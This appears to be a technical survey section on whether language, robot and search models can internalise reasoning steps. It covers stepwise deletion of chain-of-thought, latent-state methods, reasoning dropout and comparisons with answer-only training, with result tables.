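Rewards for correct answers address the imitation gap more directly, because they can encourage a search that the teacher never makes. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, determines when to use these rewards by training an extra copy of the student purely by imitation. The real student also imitates the teacher where this copy can reproduce the teacher's choice, and learns mainly from rewards elsewhere. In the example with four doors, the copy can only guess, so the student learns mainly from rewards and may discover the code. On a set of simulated tasks,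 ADVISOR beat imitation, reinforcement learning and the usual combinations of the two. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) applies related ideas to language models. It trains the teacher and student together and adds rewards for correct answers. This brought the teacher and student closer together and gave higher average accuracy than distillation alone.

The solution shown to the teacher can also come from the student's own attempts. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) start from an ordinary GRPO group, show the teacher the shortest correct attempt, and have it correct the opening of the longest wrong one. The correction's weight is proportional to 4f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it is largest when half do. Because the student wrote the supplied solution, the teacher's corrections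 are less likely to require something the student cannot do. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% over three competitions with this method, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 64.8% for self-distillation with reference solutions. Reference solutions worked better for the two smaller models, whose own successes may be less reliable guides. Choosing the shortest success could also discourage rechecking.

Other methods apply the teacher's corrections selectively. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists proposals that give corrections less weight where many next tokens are plausible, or apply them only to identified mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal estimated the benefit of perfect selection. At 135 positions where the teacher and Qwen3-4B preferred different tokens, always choosing the better one would have raised success by 11.3 points. But the model they trained to make this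 choice did no better than chance.

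## Can a model absorb reasoning steps as they are deleted from its training data?

The methods described so far remove outside text, but the model can usually still write its own reasoning. *Implicit chain of thought* removes the written reasoning too. The training data includes intermediate steps, but the final model outputs the answer without writing them. Any intermediate results exist only in its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes at each token.

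Small models have learned to multiply two 9-digit numbers as the reasoning steps were deleted from their training data. On word problems, the same training recovers only part of the benefit of writing out the steps, and in some later tests it did worse than training on answers alone.

### Predicting a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, started from a teacher that writes out its steps. As it writes, each layer computes a hidden state at each token, which gives a grid of layers by tokens. The method keeps one state per layer, moving diagonally through the grid: the first layer's state at the first reasoning token, the second layer's at a later token, and so on. Training then has three steps:

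1. A student receives the problem and the teacher's selected states, which replace its own states just after the problem. It learns to give the answer.
2. A second network, the *emulator*, learns to predict those states from the problem alone.
3. The student receives the emulator's predictions instead of the teacher's states, and the two networks train together on final answers.

The second step is harder when a problem has several valid solutions. If the teacher sometimes writes 30 + 25 and sometimes 25 + 30, the prediction with the smallest average error lies halfway between the two hidden states and may represent neither solution. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator predict several candidate states with a probability for each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, from 11.2% to 20.2%.

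The third step, which lets the networks depart from the teacher's way of reasoning, raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on GSM8K from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before this step, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards the words no longer made sense.

The number of layers seemed to limit what the system could absorb. GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on products of two 4-digit numbers but only 10% on products of two 5-digit numbers. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96% on both. The emulator also had to run at inference, so the system answered at about 70% of the speed of a model that answers directly.

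### Deleting tokens from the front

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this system with a single model and a schedule for deleting reasoning steps from its training text. They call the method stepwise internalisation. Their example is 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. In the training text, every number appears backwards, with the lowest digit first.

| Stage | Problem | Steps in the training text | Answer |
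|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

If the full chain has m tokens and the schedule has deleted s of them, training minimises

−log P(remaining tokens s + 1 to m, answer | problem).

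By stage 6, the training text is the same as for a model trained only on answers, but training starts from weights that can already produce the answer with one token of help.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training can collapse. Three measures help:

- The schedule deletes only eight tokens per pass through the data. The chains for 9-digit multiplication have 246 tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 passes.
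- The optimiser, which scales each update using a running record of past gradients, starts a new record after each deletion because the old one describes a different task.
- In about 2% of cases, the method deletes one or more tokens ahead of schedule. This gives the model some practice for the next stage.

On 7-digit multiplication, accuracy briefly fell to zero even with all three measures, but it recovered. It did not fully recover when Deng and colleagues left out the optimiser reset or the early deletions, or when they deleted 16 tokens per pass. Deleting from the end of the chain also worked much worse than deleting from the start. They suspect that a model can spread the work of early steps over all the positions in the problem, while late steps depend on earlier ones and leave the model only a few positions before the answer to do the work.

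The table compares both methods with models trained on answers alone and with models that write every step.

| Task | Model | Answers only | Distilled states (2023) | Stepwise deletion (2024) | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 digits | GPT-2 Small | 0% | not reported | 95% | 100% |
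| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 0% | not reported | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not reported | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | not reported | 51% | 68% |

On 9-digit multiplication, stepwise deletion preserved almost all the accuracy of written steps and made inference 11 times faster. On GSM8K, written steps raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy by 28 points, and stepwise deletion preserved 17 of those points. It preserved 13 of the 30 points gained with Mistral, and only 3 of the 46 gained with Phi-3.

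The multiplication results also depended on the random seed. In two otherwise identical runs on 9-digit numbers, one model solved the task after the last deletion and the other failed. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not absorb the whole chain, but a version that still wrote some of the steps exceeded 70% accuracy at four times the speed of full reasoning.

### Longer steps and newer models

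The word-problem results above come from chains of bare equations, about 20 tokens long. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested stepwise internalisation with steps written as full sentences. GPT-2 Small scored 3.2% on GSM8K, compared with 19.1% for the control trained on answers alone. Even with bare equations, Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.0%, compared with 30.9% for its control.

Shen and colleagues blame the schedule. They argue that if a model fails to absorb a step at one stage, or later forgets it, the error carries into every later stage. They were testing a rival to their own method and reported a single run, so a more carefully tuned schedule might have done better.

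In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used on-policy self-distillation instead of a deletion schedule. The teacher receives a full reasoning trace that the same model wrote in thinking mode, while the student receives only the problem and has thinking mode off. They tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and on graph colouring, where any two connected points must have different colours.

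| Task | Untrained, thinking off | Trained, thinking off | Untrained, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86% | about 92% | 94% |
| Graph colouring | 29% | 12% | 92% |

On GSM8K, the trained model still wrote nearly 300 tokens per problem, slightly more than before training. That is enough for a short worked solution, so the model may not have internalised the reasoning as fully as the result suggests. On graph colouring, the model could shorten its reasoning but still needed some of it. Responses shrank from about 1,500 tokens to 70, barely enough to list the colours, and accuracy fell below its starting level. When the teacher saw only 30% to 70% of the trace, the students wrote thousands of tokens and beat the untrained model in thinking mode by 4 to 5 points.

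### A proof for parity

Experiments cannot show why a model should learn a task when reasoning steps are gradually deleted from its training data, but fail to learn it from answers alone. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this happens on the parity task.

The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them, and the model has to discover which k positions count. Suppose there are eight inputs and the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, with values +1, −1, +1 and −1. The intermediate steps form a tree:

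- b₉ = b₁ × b₃ = −1
- b₁₀ = b₄ × b₆ = −1
- b₁₁ = b₉ × b₁₀ = +1, which is the answer.

Training on answers alone gives almost no indication of which positions matter. If a model multiplies three of the four secret values and ignores the fourth, its product matches the answer exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy therefore doesn't improve until the model has the whole set right, and with 30 inputs and 16 secret positions, there are about 145 million possible sets. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that when gradients contain small errors, no training procedure with a polynomial number of examples and updates does appreciably better than always predicting zero.

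Intermediate values divide the search into smaller ones. To learn b₉, the model has to find one pair of inputs, and 30 inputs form only 435 pairs. The product of the correct pair always equals b₉, while the product of any other pair matches it half the time. Kim and Suzuki showed that a transformer trained on such steps can learn parity efficiently, as long as it writes the steps out at inference.

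Huang and colleagues then delete the steps one level of the tree at a time. In the first stage, all the intermediate values are visible, and the first layer learns to compute b₉ and b₁₀ from the inputs. In the second stage, they replace b₉ and b₁₀ with zeros in the data. The first layer now supplies those values internally, so the second layer still has to find only one pair. The model never has to do the original search over whole sets.

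The number of stages equals the number of levels in the tree, log₂ k. With 16 secret positions, this is four stages, whereas deleting one value at a time would take 15. The tree can be this shallow because the order of multiplication does not affect the product, but in many other tasks the order of the steps matters.

Each layer multiplies two values, each +1 or −1, by averaging them and applying a fixed function. Equal values average to +1 or −1, which the function turns into +1, and unequal values average to 0, which it turns into −1. The layer only has to learn which two positions to average. At first it gives every position equal weight. The first gradient favours the correct two by an amount proportional to 1/n², and with slightly more than n² examples per stage, this signal stands out from the noise. The learning rate grows slightly faster than n², so a single update moves nearly all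 the weight onto those two positions.

The theorem shows that when n is large and k is proportional to n, a transformer with log₂ k layers learns the task after one update per stage. The transformer's error shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as n grows.

The setting is far from ordinary training of a language model:

- Training changes only the attention weights, which depend on a token's position and ignore its content.
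- Fixed gates assign each level of the tree to one layer, and a custom mask restricts each position to values from lower levels.
- After every update, the procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers, which keeps later stages from disturbing layers that have already learned their part.
- The zeros that replace the steps remain at inference. These k − 1 extra positions give the model places to hold intermediate results, whereas stepwise internalisation shortens the text.

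Writing the steps also requires knowing the secret positions. Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simplified 4-layer network with 30 inputs and 16 secret positions. The network reached 100% accuracy on new inputs, and each layer attended almost entirely to the correct pairs. They note that applying the schedule to language models would require a way to divide ordinary reasoning into levels. The proof shows that a model can retain what it learned from the steps after they are deleted, but not how often this happens in practice.

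### The circuit inside a trained multiplier

Multiplication is a less controlled test of what a model absorbs. In 12 × 34, the tens digit depends on 2 × 3, 1 × 4 and any carry from 2 × 4. With longer numbers, the middle digits depend on many such products. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 4-digit multiplication. With stepwise internalisation, it got every test answer right after 13 passes through the data. Trained on answers alone, it got fewer than 1% right even after 60 passes, and a 12-layer version did no better. These answer-only models learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in between.

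In the successful model, attention heads in the first layer each pick out a pair of digits, one from each number, and store information about their product. The second layer then gathers the products needed for the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could also read the running sum (the relevant products plus the carry) from the hidden states with a linear formula. The same method worked much less well on the model trained only on answers.

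The model had therefore learned to compute the intermediate values of long multiplication internally, but in a different order from the written steps. Those steps list partial products and sums one after another, while the network computes many products at once, at different positions. This helps explain how a 12-layer model can multiply without writing out a 246-token chain.

The model could also learn the task without written steps. When Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer model on answers and also had it predict the running sum from its hidden states, accuracy reached 99%. The extra prediction task provided the training signal about intermediate values that the control lacked. Other changes to the data can also help. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems, without any written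 steps.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line, which forces distant digits to interact. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each operation involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the task. A model's failure at multiplication may therefore be due more to how the problem is written than to the limits of internal reasoning.

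### Do language models carry out the steps internally?

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared Deng and colleagues' Mistral 7B, which was trained by stepwise internalisation, with Qwen2.5-72B, which was only told to answer at once. The models were given chains of equations, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, and asked about the last variable. Yu trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict each intermediate value from the hidden states at the last token before the answer.

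In Qwen, the probes detected the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the intermediate values, even though the model often answered correctly. In Mistral, the values appeared in order across the layers. The second value appeared at about layer 20 of 32 on three-step problems and at about layer 23 on four-step problems. On five-step problems, the last two values had not appeared by the final layer.

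Yu then reversed the order of the equations or divided every number by 10. The table gives accuracy without written steps.

| Steps | Mistral: original | Mistral: reversed | Mistral: divided by 10 | Qwen: original | Qwen: reversed | Qwen: divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

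The original problems had 20 possible answers, so Mistral's 4.8% accuracy on five-step problems is no better than guessing. Mistral had learned a real step-by-step procedure, but it worked only on short problems in a familiar format. Three Qwen2.5 models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, solved nearly all the problems in every format when they could write out their steps.

The evidence that Qwen skipped the intermediate steps is weaker, because the probes examined only one token. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on similar equations and answers, without written steps. They then swapped in hidden states from altered problems to see which states affected the answer, and found that the intermediate results were stored near the end of each equation. A probe at the last token could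 miss them. *LLMs Do Not Think Step by Step in Implicit Reasoning*, apparently an earlier version of Yu's study, applies the negative finding to language models in general, which goes well beyond this evidence.

Lin and colleagues found that the order of the equations in the training data determined what their model learned. When each equation followed from the one before, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training problems had at most five. When they shuffled the equations, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

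The model trained on shuffled equations had learned a shortcut. Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, it could combine the numbers directly as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. The shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then be subtracted. On five-step problems that never subtracted a variable, the model was right at least 90% of the time. Accuracy was between 9% and 20% when a variable was subtracted once, and about chance when this happened two or more times.

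Larger models showed the same weakness when they had to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. This supports Yu's suspicion about prompted models better than the probes do. High accuracy in one format is therefore poor evidence that a model has absorbed the steps. Changing the order of the premises, the signs and the number of steps is a much better test.

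### Replacing written steps with hidden states

Some methods delete the written steps but let the model keep computing before it answers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). It deletes steps from front to back in the same way, but replaces each with one or more hidden states. The network's final hidden state at one position becomes its input at the next without first being converted to a word. On logic puzzles that required planning, the resulting model beat one that wrote out its reasoning.

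Shen and colleagues' method, CODI, trains one model both to write the steps and to answer after six continuous states, without a deletion schedule. Training makes the model's hidden states just before the answer similar in both cases. On GSM8K, GPT-2 Small scored 43.7% with CODI and 44.1% with written steps. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written steps, compared with 30.9% when trained on answers alone.

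These scores are much better than those of stepwise internalisation, but they measure a partial withdrawal. Each continuous state depends on the one before, so six states require six successive passes through the network. The model has lost its written text and kept much of the sequential computation that the text made possible. The methods in this section differ in what they leave in place:

| Method | What the model does at inference |
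|---|---|
| Distilled states | Answers directly, with help from the emulator |
| Stepwise internalisation | Answers directly |
| Parity proof | Answers in one pass, with blank positions in place of the steps |
| Masked self-distillation | Writes a solution without a thinking block |
| Coconut and CODI | Computes several hidden states in sequence, then answers |

It is unclear how much the continuous states contribute. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the number of continuous states in Coconut from 6 to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speedup fell from 3.14× to 1.38×. If each added state carried out another useful step, accuracy should have risen, at least on problems that needed more steps.

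A suitable control keeps the deletion schedule and the extra positions but fills those positions with learned inputs that carry no information from one position to the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of control, and another that changes the order of the training stages, to separate the effect of the continuous states from that of the schedule.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed Coconut through training to see whether its answers still responded to the reasoning. With written chains, measured responsiveness stayed near 0.7 for problems of every length. With Coconut, it fell for problems of each length at about the stage when their last written step disappeared.

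## Does training on reasoning help a model that skips it at inference?

Stepwise internalisation gradually deletes reasoning from the training text. A simpler approach is to leave the reasoning in the training data and turn it off at inference. Some robot and search models trained this way kept much of the gain, but a coding agent lost almost all of it.

Reasoning data could improve a model in three ways:

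- Better internal representations. To write that a cup is to the left of the gripper, a robot's model has to extract the cup's position from the image, which also helps it choose a movement.
- An easier path through training. The model can learn to turn the words "move left" into a motor command before it learns to get from the image to the command without the words.
- Extra computation at inference. Each written token gives the model another round of processing before it acts.

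The extra computation disappears along with the written tokens, so only the other two effects can survive.

### Separating the explanations with robots

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested these explanations on models that take a camera image and an instruction and output robot movements as tokens. In *embodied chain of thought*, the model writes out a plan, the current subtask, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects before each movement. They compared a model that always writes this text with one trained without it, and with several that learn from it but skip it at inference.

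Reasoning pre-training separates the two skills:

1. The model learns to write the reasoning from the image and instruction, without predicting any movement.
2. It then trains on movements alone.
3. At inference it goes straight from the image to the movement.

Reasoning dropout combines them:

1. The model learns to write the reasoning and then the movement.
2. A random share of the training examples omits the reasoning, so the model also practises moving without it.
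3. At inference the user can turn the reasoning off or on.

A variant called scaffolding also shows the reasoning before the movement in some examples, but never trains the model to write the reasoning. This tests whether seeing the reasoning makes the movements easier to learn. Another variant, co-training, mixes reasoning-only and movement-only examples from the start. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation alone by inserting 100 to 300 meaningless tokens during both training and inference.

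The table gives success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, averaged over three levels of difficulty. It also gives success rates for a real robot arm on tasks based on the BridgeData V2 dataset.

| Policy | Writes reasoning at inference | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees reasoning | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Always reasons | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
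| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3% | not tested |
| Co-training | No | 69.3% | not tested |
| 100 meaningless tokens | No | 63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, dropout kept nearly all of the 9.2-point advantage of the policy that always reasons. Each policy made 13,500 attempts, so noise in the tests is small. Dropout differs from scaffolding only in that the model also learns to write the reasoning, and this added 6.1 points. This suggests that training on reasoning helps mainly by improving the model's representations. Scaffolding's gain of 2.9 points is weaker evidence that reasoning helps by making training easier. The meaningless tokens lowered success, so extra computation alone did not help this 1-billion-parameter model.

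Pre-training produced almost three times the gain of co-training, though both used the same reasoning data. Chen and colleagues suspect that co-training lets a model learn reasoning and movement with largely separate weights, so its movements never come to depend on what it learned from the reasoning data.

On the real robot, pre-training kept 70% of the advantage and dropout kept 37%. These estimates are less precise because each policy made only about 111 attempts. Pre-training's lead over the policy that never saw reasoning is 18.9 points, with a 95% margin of about 13 points. Dropout's lead is 9.9 points, which could be noise. Turning the reasoning back on improved the dropout policy on the real robot but not in simulation. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of the real robot's training data, which covers thousands of tasks, whereas LIBERO-90 repeats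 90 tasks with similar plans that a model can memorise.

Results on individual tasks fit this account, although each comes from only a few attempts. Both policies that skipped reasoning always succeeded at placing an object to the left or right of another, a common instruction in the training data. At reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the pre-training policy never succeeded, the dropout policy succeeded 22.2% of the time, and the policy that always reasons succeeded 66.7% of the time. Writing down an unfamiliar object's location seems to help the robot find it.

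Skipping the reasoning also makes the robot much faster. The policies without it produce 3 to 4 movements per second on a consumer graphics card. The policy that always reasons produces 0.3 to 0.5 on the same card, and 1 to 1.2 on a faster data-centre chip with optimised software.

### Which annotations help

Robot reasoning data usually comes from models that label recorded movements, and these models make mistakes. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares eight kinds of annotation to find which are worth learning. The table shows the percentage-point change in success from each kind on VLABench, a simulated test of robot manipulation. The pre-training data came from Bridge.

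| Annotations in training | No pre-training | Pre-training, no dropout | Pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (success rate)* | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Direction of movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, direction and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
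| All eight | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The annotations that helped when used alone all describe the movement. Goals, plans and subtasks slightly lowered success on their own, but combining a subtask with a direction and a path helped.

Gripper positions and object boxes did little harm when they came from the simulator, where the locations are exact. In the pre-training data, automatic detectors supplied them, and a box could jump between two nearly identical frames, so the model had to learn different text for the same scene. Dropout removed most of the damage and roughly doubled the benefit of the path annotation.

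Dropout could work here in two ways. It reduces how often the model trains on faulty labels, and it teaches the model to act without first writing text that may contain an error, such as a wrong box that can lead to a wrong movement. The table doesn't separate these effects, but either would let a model benefit from the annotations without depending on the ones it writes itself.

Even with dropout, additional reasoning data didn't always help. When the model still wrote movements as tokens after the reasoning, pre-training on Bridge raised its success rate on familiar VLABench tasks by 1.0 point, but adding three more datasets left the rate 3.6 points below that of the model with no pre-training. The final system, ERVLA, therefore uses a separate network to produce movements from the language model's internal states. It skips written reasoning at inference. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version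 of LIBERO, it succeeded on 86.9% of tasks, compared with 70.8% for a control trained without reasoning annotations.

Besides training on reasoning annotations, ERVLA trains the language model to predict several candidate movements and estimate their errors. With the annotations but without this extra task, the system scored 61.9%, lower than the control that had the extra task but no reasoning.

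### Giving the reasoning back

If a model has absorbed the reasoning from its training, supplying it again at inference should add little. *SkillReason* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search model that finds written skills for agents. For example, a user might ask how to keep an industrial robot arm on course when its load keeps changing. The best skill covers control methods that adapt to uncertainty, although the request never mentions them.

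The model, with 0.6 billion parameters, turns the request and each skill into a vector and ranks the skills by similarity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30,000 training requests, each with an explanation of the capabilities it called for. In the first stage of training, the model learned to:

- find the right skill from the request alone;
- find it from the request and explanation together;
- give similar rankings in both cases;
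- write the explanation itself.

In a second stage, the model wrote its own explanations, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that improved the search. At inference, the model receives only the request.

Jiang and colleagues then had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, write an explanation for every test request and added it to the input. The table gives the percentage of correct skills that the model ranked first. The control trained on the same 30,000 requests without explanations.

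| Search model and input | SkillReason-Bench | SRA-Bench | SkillRet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, request only | 29.9 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Control, request only | 35.2 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| After stage one, request only | 42.3 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| After stage two, request only | 45.2 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| After stage two, with 235B explanation | 45.0 | 56.2 | 52.0 |

Including explanations in the first stage of training added 2.8 to 9.9 points over the control, so the model learned something from them that it could apply when given only the request. Adding explanations again at inference changed scores little on two of the tests but added 3.4 points on SRA-Bench, where training on explanations had helped least. The model probably learned less of what that test requires.

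The small gaps on the other two tests do not prove absorption, because the 235B model's explanations may have contained little that was useful for those searches. An experimenter could check this by giving the same explanations to the control. If they raised its score on SkillReason-Bench from 35.2% to about 45%, training would appear to have replaced what the explanations supply. If its score barely changed, the test would provide little evidence about absorption.

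Even that result wouldn't show that the search model carries out the reasoning internally. It may have learned that certain requests tend to go with certain technical terms, which is enough to put their vectors close together. This model also searches in a single decision, without writing anything, so adding an explanation is not the reverse of removing a chain of thought that a model normally uses.

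Skipping the written explanation at inference cuts search time from 3,151 milliseconds to 32, and writing one doesn't consistently improve the results.

### A coding agent that still has to think

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) found the opposite with Qwen3-32B, which already reasoned at length before they trained it. Their training data came from attempts by a stronger agent, Qwen3.6-27B, to fix problems in software repositories. Each example had an empty thinking block, a summary of the stronger agent's reasoning that averaged 20 tokens, and the command that agent had issued. They then tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

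| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| After training | 21.7% | 5.1% |

Training raised the success rate by 15.9 points with thinking on but only 0.9 points with thinking off, which is well within the variation between runs. Turning thinking off lowered the starting model's success rate only slightly, but that rate was already low with thinking on.

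An unfamiliar format cannot explain the fall, because the test with thinking off starts each response with an empty thinking block, exactly as in training. The student had never practised these tasks with its thinking block filled. Training seems to have taught it a way of working that it could use only with the help of its own reasoning. The content of the summaries mattered too. In the same experiment with a 4-billion-parameter student and thinking on, the success rate was 15.1% with the right summaries and 3.7% when Kopiczko and colleagues shuffled them among the training examples.

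Several differences from the robot and search experiments could explain this result. A search is one decision, whereas the coding agent averaged 48 responses per problem with thinking on, so small losses can accumulate. If all 48 had to succeed, an agent with a 96.9% success rate per step would solve 22% of problems, and one with 94% would solve 5%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a modest loss at each step could still explain most of the fall. Without thinking, the agent also averaged 65 responses, close to the limit of 75, so some runs may have ended before it found a solution.

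The novelty of the test tasks is another likely factor. The simulated robot practised the same 90 tasks it was tested on, while Kopiczko and colleagues removed every test repository from the coding agent's training data. Each bug needs its own diagnosis, which a model can't memorise. The robot experiments also support this explanation, since skipping reasoning reduced the dropout policy's performance more on the varied real-world tasks.

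The starting models also differed. Qwen3-32B could already reason, so training could improve its actions by changing how it used that ability. The robot and search models did not already reason in a comparable way. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Even within programming, the value of reasoning depends on the task. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that Qwen models did 34 points better with reasoning on tests of working out a program's input or output. On two tests of writing code, reasoning neither consistently helped nor hurt. Working out what a program does requires following its steps in order, while a model can write many common functions from memory.

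### Comparisons with answer-only training

A model that does well without reasoning at inference may not have benefited from the reasoning in its training data, so the fairest test is to compare it with a matched control trained only on the answers.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, used one for a task in which a model scores how relevant each of 100 passages is to a search query. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 386,000 examples labelled by DeepSeek-R1, with or without its reasoning. To turn reasoning off, they filled the thinking block with a stock sentence saying the thinking was finished. The table gives a standard ranking score out of 100. MS MARCO resembles the training data, and BRIGHT contains queries meant to require reasoning.

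| Model size | MS MARCO: answer-only | MS MARCO: reasoning on | MS MARCO: reasoning off | BRIGHT: answer-only | BRIGHT: reasoning on | BRIGHT: reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

Turning off the reasoning often improved the ranking, but the models trained only on answers stayed ahead in every case. On BRIGHT, the 7B model improved by 3 points with reasoning turned off. If Jedidi and colleagues had compared the model only with itself, this gain might have looked like evidence that it had absorbed the reasoning. But the control, which was trained without any reasoning, scored slightly higher.

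The task partly explains this. A good ranking also has to separate passages that are only partly relevant, but written reasoning usually ends in a firm verdict, so the 7B model gave almost every passage a score near 0 or 1 when it reasoned. With reasoning off, 21.4% of the model's scores on one test fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

The training method may also matter. These models never practised answering without reasoning, whereas reasoning dropout, reasoning pre-training and SkillReason all include this practice. The comparison is therefore evidence against simply training on reasoning and switching it off at inference, but it doesn't show whether dropout would have beaten answer-only training.

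Evidence from question answering is also mixed. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) compares training with and without written explanations on questions about industrial equipment. Asking for a direct answer at inference usually worked best, and the value of training on explanations depended on the model. The study recommends trying answer-only training first.

Another option is to put the reasoning after the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) trained ten models to justify correct answers to about 3,500 mathematics problems, updating the models only on the justifications. At inference, the user could stop the model as soon as it had answered. They suggest that a model that has to justify an answer prepares some of the justification before answering.

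Most of the benefit on AMC 8, a competition for younger students, came without training. The ten models averaged 15.4% when they answered directly, 19.9% when the prompt asked them to answer first and then justify, and 22.0% after training. On GSM8K the three averages were 27.2%, 27.3% and 27.7%. Sin and colleagues did not train a control on the answers alone, so the extra 2.1 points on AMC 8 may not depend on the justifications.

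### Is the reasoning really off?

A model can still write out its reasoning when an experimenter turns off its thinking mode or asks for only the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for a final answer without any working. On MATH-500, 43% of the responses were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of a sample of these contained a reasoning step.

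They compared this with a forced answer, in which they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. On the questions where models had given long responses, accuracy was 17.7% with the forced answer, 38.0% when they requested a direct answer, and 46.9% when they requested step-by-step reasoning. Much of what looked like direct answering was therefore reasoning. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, step-by-step reasoning seemed to add only 2.7 points over the requested answers, but 16.0 over the forced ones.

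In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models that skipped the thinking block matched their usual results on theorem proving with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. But the response in that task is itself a proof, so many of the reasoning steps are still written out.

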